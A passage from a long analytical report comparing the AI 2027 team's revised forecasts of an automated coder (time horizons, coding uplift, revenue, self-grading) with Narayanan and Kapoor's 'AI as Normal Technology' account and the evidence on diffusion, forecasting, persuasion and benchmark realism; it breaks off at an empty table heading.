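The team says that corrections like this are normal in a young field, and November 2029 is well within the method's original 80% interval, which ran to 2039. But 27 months is a big correction to a forecast that supports a scenario in which the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland first told titotal that the critique would not move the team's overall median significantly, but later amended his reply to say that it plausibly would.

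Titotal also objected to a graph the team had circulated, in which a steeply rising curve ran through METR's measurements, because the curve had not come from the simulation. The team conceded this and later found that an error in the code had also distorted the curve. For 2025, the curve showed longer horizons than a typical run of the actual model, so the team argues that the mistake made new results look less favourable to its forecast. That is true of the 2025 results, but people had still been checking new AI models against a curve that the forecast never produced.

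### Gaps that nobody has listed

A critic of the benchmarks-and-gaps method argued that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so once AI crosses the gaps on a list, new ones appear. The critic also thought the list had missed the most discussed gap, the ability to come up with new ideas. Some of what matters may never appear in any benchmark, because it depends on local knowledge and on judgement that nobody has written down.

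The forecasters replied that a superhuman coder doesn't much need new ideas, and that AI can already produce some. This fits their definition, which leaves the choice of experiments to people. They also thought earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from real work than RE-Bench. But they accepted the history as a warning, since people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence.

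Lifland allows 5.5 months for any gaps missing from his list, compared with about 37 months for the six he names. In effect, he assumes that the list covers nearly nine tenths of the distance. This allowance is too small to meet the critic's objection. If the critic is right about how such lists usually fare, the unlisted gaps could easily be as large as the listed ones, but on the bell curve that the simulation fits to Lifland's interval, there is only about a 7% chance that they take more than 37 months.

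He came closer to meeting it outside the model. His overall median of 2030 was later than the method's, mostly because he expected things the model left out to cause delay. He now thinks 2030 looks more right, as he explained in an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. He still lengthens his forecasts for the same reason, though by less. The team has since dropped the RE-Bench method, so its model no longer adds up a list of gaps or includes that allowance, but unknown obstacles remain a problem.

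### Whether the money would last

The same critic doubted that investors would fund the research. In *AI 2027* the leading company takes in $140 billion in 2027, while OpenAI's forecast at the time had its revenue passing $125 billion only in 2029. If the money ran out before AI could automate coding, a one-year delay in the technology might stretch to the mid-2030s or later. The forecasters expected any slowdown to be more gradual, because an AI close to automating coding would earn more and attract more investment.

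The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. This gave the forecasters no reason to move their dates later, though it doesn't fully answer the critic, who was also concerned about losses.

### How the dates moved

The forecasters made some of the largest changes without prompting from critics. In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland revised the forecast to include diminishing returns to research. As a field makes progress, each further improvement takes more work, so a given amount of help from AI produces less progress. The revision delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 months under one of the two methods and by 8 months under the other.

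The *AI Futures Model*, which the team released on 31 December 2025, moved the dates much more, delaying them by three to five years. This was largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before coding is fully automated. The coding error titotal had found also affected the modelling of this speedup, but correcting the formula and lowering the estimate of AI's help are separate changes.

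The new model forecasts a milestone the team calls the automated coder. An AI system reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team considers this somewhat easier than the superhuman coder, which must also meet the requirements for speed and number of copies.

The dates then reversed and moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

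| Revision | Main change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later under one method, 8 under the other |
| December 2025, reply to titotal | Correction of the coding error | 9 months later |
| December 2025, new model | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | METR's revised task suite, among other reasons | About 18 months earlier |
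| August 2026 | Two new ways of estimating the date | Slightly earlier |

These effects overlap and belong to different models, so they cannot be added up. The forecasters' own medians had changed surprisingly little by April 2026. When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. A year later, each gave the same year as before for the automated coder, an easier milestone. Their expectations had therefore moved later, but by much less than the December model had suggested.

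### Measuring the work instead of the test

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed how it sets the date. The *AI Futures Model* tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The date depends on how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Until August, the team estimated this amount from METR's time horizons alone. It now says this method has huge weaknesses. Besides the dispute over the curve, nobody knows whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

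The team therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and now gives the most weight to uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the team extends the trend in the amount above 1. In the simplest version, that amount doubles at a steady pace:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

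Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time of the excess over 1 at five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model also shortens the doubling time as AI nears the automation of all coding, but the results are similar.

The required uplift affects the forecast date much less here than the required horizon did in the old method. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's central value, adds less than four months in the simple formula. By contrast, Lifland's and Jurkovic's required horizons differed by a factor of 80, which changes the date by 28 months at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

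The present uplift is much more of a problem, because estimates of it differ widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. At the other end, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two values, the simple formula gives these dates:

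| Uplift assumed for August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 13 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth.

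He accepts that the employees probably exaggerate but argues that a steady exaggeration would not affect the growth rate. Differences between the two surveys weaken his argument. The earlier figure is the median for a group selected from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from the change in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

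Even so, uplift is better than time horizons for dealing with the gap between benchmarks and work. Vague instructions, huge codebases and poor feedback already slow engineers down when they use AI, so a good measurement of uplift would include their effects, and forecasters would not have to guess how many months each one adds to the forecast.

But uplift measured today reflects the tasks that AI can already help with. The remaining tasks may be the hardest, and an automated coder has to do those too. The full model has a setting for whether coding tasks all become automatable at around the same level of capability or include a long tail that AI masters only much later. Dealing with the conflicting wishes of dozens of colleagues, which FutureSearch worried about, would belong in that tail. An engineer who works twice as fast with AI provides little evidence about how long the tail is.

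Brendan Halstead, who makes the forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, suggests that uplift might grow more slowly once the main obstacle is whether engineers can trust an AI's judgement and intentions, rather than its technical skill. Partly because of unknowns like this, he lowers the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

Revenue does less to solve the problem. Each 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, has so far coincided with a tenfold rise in the leading AI company's revenue. The team extends this trend to the revenue it expects when the automated coder arrives. Paying customers are evidence that AI is useful for something, but the team has to guess that level of revenue, as it did the required time horizon, and there is no obvious reason why reaching it would mean that AI can replace engineers. As the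 team acknowledges, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to serving customers.

Kokotajlo is encouraged that all three anchors give him nearly the same date, and he says he guessed the inputs without working out the results. However, the team admits that it may have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift values. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but it is weaker evidence that they are right.

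The meaning of the forecasts also changed. The dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Previously the team had not settled this, and its written materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some of the forecasters did not. Such a forecast could be correct about the technology even if the automated coder arrived years later than predicted.

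### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, using data up to the end of that year. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. It concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. The team didn't want these to dominate, so it grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping made the scenario look worse, so the team doesn't seem to have chosen the method to flatter it.

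The individual results vary a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Measured against the faulty curve that the team had circulated, the pace was only 0.66.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
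- The speed-up of AI software research was well behind schedule. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

The last result comes mainly from a mistake about the starting point. When the team wrote the scenario, it had not yet seen METR's study, in which experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. In a discussion below the post, the AI Futures Project said that uplift had grown significantly during 2025 and that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. That may be fair about the growth rate, but the mistake also illustrates the problem with forecasting from benchmarks, because time horizons were on schedule while AI helped researchers much less than the team had believed.

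Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, while the SWE-bench score fell behind. Forecasts in a survey about 2025, which the team helped to analyse in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, missed in the same directions. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned. So it isn't generally true that AI's commercial effects lag behind what forecasters expect from its scores.

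In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Some of the increase may come from changes in the grading. The team dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and the SWE-bench score among these had been one of the scenario's clearest misses. The team also reported new misses: China had not consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026, and a survey of how much the public cares about AI showed no increase.

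The team graded itself in both rounds. It published its February estimates in a spreadsheet and reported results that count against it, but it also chose the measures, estimated the quantities that nobody had measured well, and decided which curve to use for time horizons. An outside grader could reasonably have reached a different percentage using the same events.

The method also assumes that events are following the scenario and that only their speed is uncertain. Most of the graded predictions concern the period before AI automates coding, when Narayanan and Kapoor also expect rapid gains on benchmarks. A pace of 75% is therefore weak evidence of whether research will accelerate afterwards. The team wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

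## How does the normal-technology account get from capability to effect?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effect on the economy into four stages. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits and that better AI would not remove most of them. They never convert a benchmark score into a date. Their main examples involve older kinds of AI, so much of their argument depends on whether the same lessons apply to the language models of 2026.

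### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their scheme from diffusion-of-innovations theory, a body of research on how new technologies spread. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion consists of early adoption, in which individuals learn to use the products, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. The table follows Narayanan's slides.

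| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with built-in AI | Uplift studies | Unreliable models, the remaining work of building a product, the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
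| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and might now be overlooking other good ideas. But they add that AI's effects would be slow even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

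"AI as Normal Technology" places the main delay in a loop between innovation and diffusion. Developers learn about a product's faults when people use it, and people use it more as it improves, so slow adoption also slows the product's development. With electricity, computers and the internet, the loop took several decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

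In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made them efficient. The bottlenecks tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

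Narayanan and Kapoor accept that increasingly general AI is making the product stage unnecessary in some fields, because people can simply ask the AI for what they want. Language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build, and the program AlphaZero taught itself chess from little more than a description of the game. But they deny that this holds for products in general. Social media companies use increasingly general machine learning to recommend posts, yet their recommendation systems can still include about a million lines of hand-written code. This example is weaker in 2026, now that the two have acknowledged in their newsletter that AI agents can work on some large coding projects for very long periods.

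### What a benchmark leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmarks useful for tracking progress in methods but misleading about products. The bar exam is their best-known example, but their explanation applies to most professions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a clear right answer, while preparing a legal filing is harder to test because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI took them over are therefore the hardest to put in a benchmark.

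An article in Communications of the ACM gives another reason to distrust exam results. Exam designers try out questions on people and keep the ones that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. A question about an obscure rule may work well because people who know the rule usually know how to apply it too, but those abilities don't necessarily go together in a machine. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar shift in AI research. Researchers once used benchmarks mainly to compare methods, but people now treat the scores as a sign of real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence.

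Forecasting questions have the same weakness, because they need outcomes that nobody can dispute. The forecasting platform Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn little from this forecast about whether AI will replace anyone at work.

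These arguments show that scores exaggerate usefulness, but scores could still help with forecasting. If the gap between scores and usefulness stayed roughly constant, rising scores would still mean rising usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim that scores can keep rising while AI still can't do much of the useful work. Their examples make this plausible but don't measure how often it happens.

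"AI as Normal Technology" holds that the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. In April 2025, the paper interpreted the existing uplift studies as showing that AI usually gave professionals modest help and seldom replaced them. The AI Futures Project has since moved towards the same kind of evidence, and its August 2026 forecast gives the most weight to coding uplift. The two sides now disagree more about how far the trend will go than about what to measure.

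A high average can also hide how a system fails. Suppose two AI systems each handle 95 of 100 customer refunds correctly and get the same score on a benchmark that reports only the average. One always fails on refunds in foreign currencies, so the company can give those to a person and leave the rest to the AI. The other fails on five refunds that nobody can predict, so someone has to check all 100, and the AI saves much less work.

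Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the capability–reliability gap, meaning that a system may be able to do a task without doing it dependably. They regard it as a major barrier to AI agents that book travel or deal with customers. Mistakes in those jobs are far less serious than mistakes in driving, but still serious enough to make it hard for agents to learn from real-world experience. METR's 80% time horizon partly accounts for reliability, but a company could hardly let a system handle refunds if it got one in five wrong.

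### The sepsis tool

One of the essay's two main examples is a tool that warns hospitals of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that is present in one in three patients who die in hospital. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, developed the tool and reported good results from its own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

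Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on an independent study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Epic told customers that its tool could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time. The researchers found 63%, on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the data that Epic used to build the model, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in the company's tests the model could get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Later research supports this explanation. When researchers gave the tool only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for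 early sepsis detection* (2024).

A cleaner test would have caught that mistake, but it would not have shown how well the tool works in a particular hospital. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes research in which the tool performed worse in hospitals that had more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A contributor to the medical journal AJMC defends the tool in *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, arguing that validation studies examine a model in isolation and that critics have ignored hospitals where the tool improved care. This defence doesn't vindicate the company's accuracy figures, but it does support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a tool's usefulness depends on how people work with it.

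The essay uses this case to support its claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The case is good evidence that a test can mislead, but poor evidence for that claim. Malcom reports that more than half of US hospitals use the tool, so concern about safety evidently did not stop hospitals from adopting a model with a serious hidden fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor have broader evidence for slow diffusion. They listed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, since simple models are easier to check, but the list alone can't rule out others, such as cost or a lack of benefit from newer methods.

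### Self-driving cars

AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and data from those drives improved the software. But crashes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last, and the process took more than two decades.

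Suppose a developer has to go from a thousand miles of driving experience to a billion. If each round can be ten times as large as the previous one, that takes six rounds. If safety limits each round to twice the previous one, it takes 20. At one round a year, the safety limit adds 14 years, even though the learning method is the same.

Developers who accept more risk don't necessarily get their products into use sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the most cautious, Waymo, is also the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, but they show how regulators and the market can limit the speed of deployment even where the technology itself doesn't.

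### Does the argument carry over to language models?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander of the *AI 2027* team replied to both cases. He considers the sepsis tool a relic of the 2010s. A hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its doctors, so even the boldest adopter was a cautious institution. But a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without anyone's permission, and Alexander says many already do. This is a good objection to the idea that institutions control early adoption. It is weaker at the adaptation stage, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital changing how it is organised.

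Alexander objects that the two decades spent testing self-driving cars reflect a weakness of current AI rather than anything about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He attributes the difference to AI's poor data efficiency, meaning that it needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. In his view, Narayanan and Kapoor simply assume that AI will never overcome this weakness, or at least will never learn from less data than people need. He expects data efficiency to improve along with computing power and algorithms.

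The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, because teenagers have years of experience of the physical world before their first driving lesson. However, language models also start with broad knowledge, which makes Alexander's expectation more plausible for them than it was for early self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated his argument, noting that language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt. But they add that the range of these tasks is limited, and that there may be no single breakthrough that extends this ability to all the others. This is a reason to expect data efficiency to improve slowly, but not to think it will stop improving at the human level.

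Better data efficiency would shorten the learning, but someone would still have to show that the learning had worked. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. The regulator then has to see about 30,000 cases without such a mistake, because a system that failed exactly once in 10,000 cases would get through that many by luck only 5% of the time:

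(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

The number of real cases needed for proof is the same whether the system learned from a billion examples or from ten. Simulated cases might replace some of them if regulators trusted the simulation. Society also doesn't demand this kind of proof from teenagers, perhaps because people understand how other people tend to fail. An AI with equally familiar failures might not have to meet such a strict standard either.

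Narayanan and Kapoor also list limits outside the AI system. Organisations never write down much of what they know, and privacy rules keep companies from pooling their data. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not and should not let these expand rapidly. Alexander answers that some people learn a great deal about society from reading and conversation, and that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. Such conversations might well help an AI understand people or offices, but they would not reveal whether a new drug damages the liver after two years.

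The lesson of self-driving cars therefore applies best to work where mistakes are dangerous or slow to appear. It applies much less to the work that *AI 2027* depends on, research inside an AI company, where a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise another limit to the scheme. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they explain that only their argument about the economy depends on slow diffusion. An attacker who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits, so their argument about misuse relies instead on society's ability to defend itself and recover. Even if the four stages describe the economy correctly, AI could do serious harm long before its effects show up in productivity figures.

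### Can events refute the account?

The account gives no dates because its core, according to its authors, is a causal framework for how AI affects society, not any particular effect. They call this a very weak claim, "almost tautological" to anyone who already shares it, and describe the account as a prescription as much as a prediction. A forecasting error can't refute a prescription, though the prescription may still be bad advice.

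Alexander says his team could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a probability for transformative AI by any date. So he guessed from their analogy with the Industrial Revolution that it would be 50 to 100 years before whatever follows the world they describe, and he makes clear that this estimate is his own.

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor think no model release should change anyone's mind, so they told their new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the essay. They also counted GPT-5 as a different kind of success. It chose automatically when to reason at length, which greatly increased the use of "thinking" models, and they took this as a sign that companies were shifting their focus from models to products.

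"AI as Normal Technology" can reasonably ignore model releases, because its claim is about the later stages and needs evidence from them. But it doesn't say how fast those stages would have to go to prove it wrong. Slow effects support the account, while effects over ten or fifteen years might count either as a failure of the account or as a quick case of normal diffusion.

Some outcomes would still count clearly against the normal-technology account. If a new capability led to a large jump in productivity across many industries within two or three years, it would be hard to maintain that organisations take decades to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor have also agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular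 field. They write that crossing such thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If agents were capable enough to transform a field and little changed there for years, that would show the barriers were real.

*AI 2027* is not easy to refute either, because one of Lifland's 80% intervals for the superhuman coder ran from 2025 to after 2050. But he attached probabilities to his dates, so others can score his forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to quantify their own forecasts.

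### Forecasting world events

"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two predictions about AI's abilities that can be tested sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI far outperforms people only at tasks where human limits matter a great deal, such as chess, where people are limited by their speed. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can perform, and trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

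Alexander agrees that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason to place that limit at the human level. Forecasting improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who beat earlier experts, and improved again when platforms learned to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander says someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits had reached the limit.

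Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them. They think the ceiling can rise, because better polls make elections easier to forecast and people can use AI to improve too. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit much from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the available accuracy.

In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead of AI at forecasting and projected that AI might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The platform runs regular contests in which a team of professionals and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

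| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, the professionals were well ahead of the bots. By summer 2026, the professionals' lead was so small that it could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

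Other results look better for AI. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. Hundreds of entrants competed on a wide variety of questions, not only geopolitical ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AI equals human forecasters. The same article cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI had probably become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

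In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) gives more weight to trading profits. He believes the founder of a forecasting company who told him that his own AI had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The *Hindustan Times* describes a similar gain as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Even if the story is true, a result from the top of a long list of traders is weak evidence of how well AI forecasts on average. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, reports a smaller gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

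The prediction has survived so far, because the closest comparison with trained teams shows a tie. A tie would appear if people were near the limit of possible performance and AI had just reached it, but it would also appear for a while if AI were about to pull ahead. The change between spring and summer was too small to tell these possibilities apart.

The reasoning behind the prediction looks less secure. The Preseen forecaster thinks AI's enormous advantage is speed, because it can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If such research improves forecasts, forecasting resembles chess more than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. The best human forecasters now use AI for research too, so contests between people and bots may increasingly compare AI working alone with AI under human supervision. That would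 not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor, but it makes their prediction harder to score.

### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion shows more clearly whether AI or humans did better, but it matches the wording of the prediction less closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

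AI shifted opinions further than every human group it faced. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9, and elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for them, by 4.6. Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

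When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Here too, the human limit on speed mattered, in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were close to the ceiling.

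"AI as Normal Technology", however, made its prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people lose nothing by changing their rating of a policy. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing this. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

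Before Hackenburg and colleagues published their test, Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed a similar one in their essay. In that earlier study, AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often donate voluntarily. The objection applies even more strongly to £1. Some donors may regret the gift, but most would not say they had acted against their interests. The new result therefore contradicts the broader idea that people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be, but it doesn't test the narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their interests.

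The claim about persuasion may stay untested for some time. To test it properly, researchers would have to try to talk people into something that really harms them, such as handing over their savings, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that. Evidence from real fraud cases could help, but it would rarely show how a skilled human swindler would have done with the same victim.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect had vanished. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers also doubt that campaigns could easily get people to chat for 14 minutes without paying them. A campaign with the most persuasive AI would still need voters willing to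 talk to it, probably more than once.

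## How closely do test tasks resemble real work?

Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess how far real work differs from METR's tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor relied mostly on examples to argue that it differs a lot. Researchers have since measured parts of the difference by asking software maintainers to judge AI-written code, timing developers with and without AI, and giving an AI agent a job outside a test environment. Where the results can be converted into months of AI progress, performance on realistic work lags behind test scores by very roughly a year. But nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that take people minutes or hours, while the forecasts depend on projects that take months.

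### What METR's tasks leave out

METR designed most of its tasks to require economically useful skills, such as fixing a subtle bug, but it had to simplify the conditions to score many AI models on many tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the instructions usually run from a sentence to a few paragraphs, and that a program scores the result. The agent can do everything by typing commands. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, there are no colleagues or competitors, and one mistake seldom ruins an attempt.

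An engineer at an AI company may start from a vague request, work on code that others are changing at the same time, and have to ration computing power between experiments. The engineer also works with far more code than a test task involves. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that saturating RE-Bench involves changing about 250 lines, in files that total about 500. One of their later milestones requires work in codebases a thousand times larger.

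METR's tasks also require little context, which here means knowledge that experienced employees use but that isn't in the instructions. For example, someone who maintains software may guess the cause of a bug because they remember a similar one. They may also know whether their organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix real issues in one of METR's own code repositories. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. METR gave the same issues to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models succeeded roughly as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon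 therefore seems to compare AI with a capable person who is new to the code. By these figures, a horizon of one hour might correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

The effect of not knowing the code is less clear on longer projects. METR had times for both a contractor and a maintainer on only four issues. In each case the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer, whether the maintainer's fix took 5 minutes or 20. The extra time looks like a fixed amount needed to get to know the code, and if it stayed the same, it would add less than 4% to a 40-hour project. Lifland similarly says that people have time to acquire the context on longer tasks. But bigger codebases take longer to learn, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much.

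AI models also struggle for different reasons than newcomers. The contractors often didn't know the repository's tools, while the models could use the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. One issue required only simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer about five minutes, but the models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

Differences between test tasks and real work can make AI look either better or worse than it is. The table lists the main differences by the direction in which they bias the measured time horizon.

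| Feature of METR's tests | Effect on AI's measured ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
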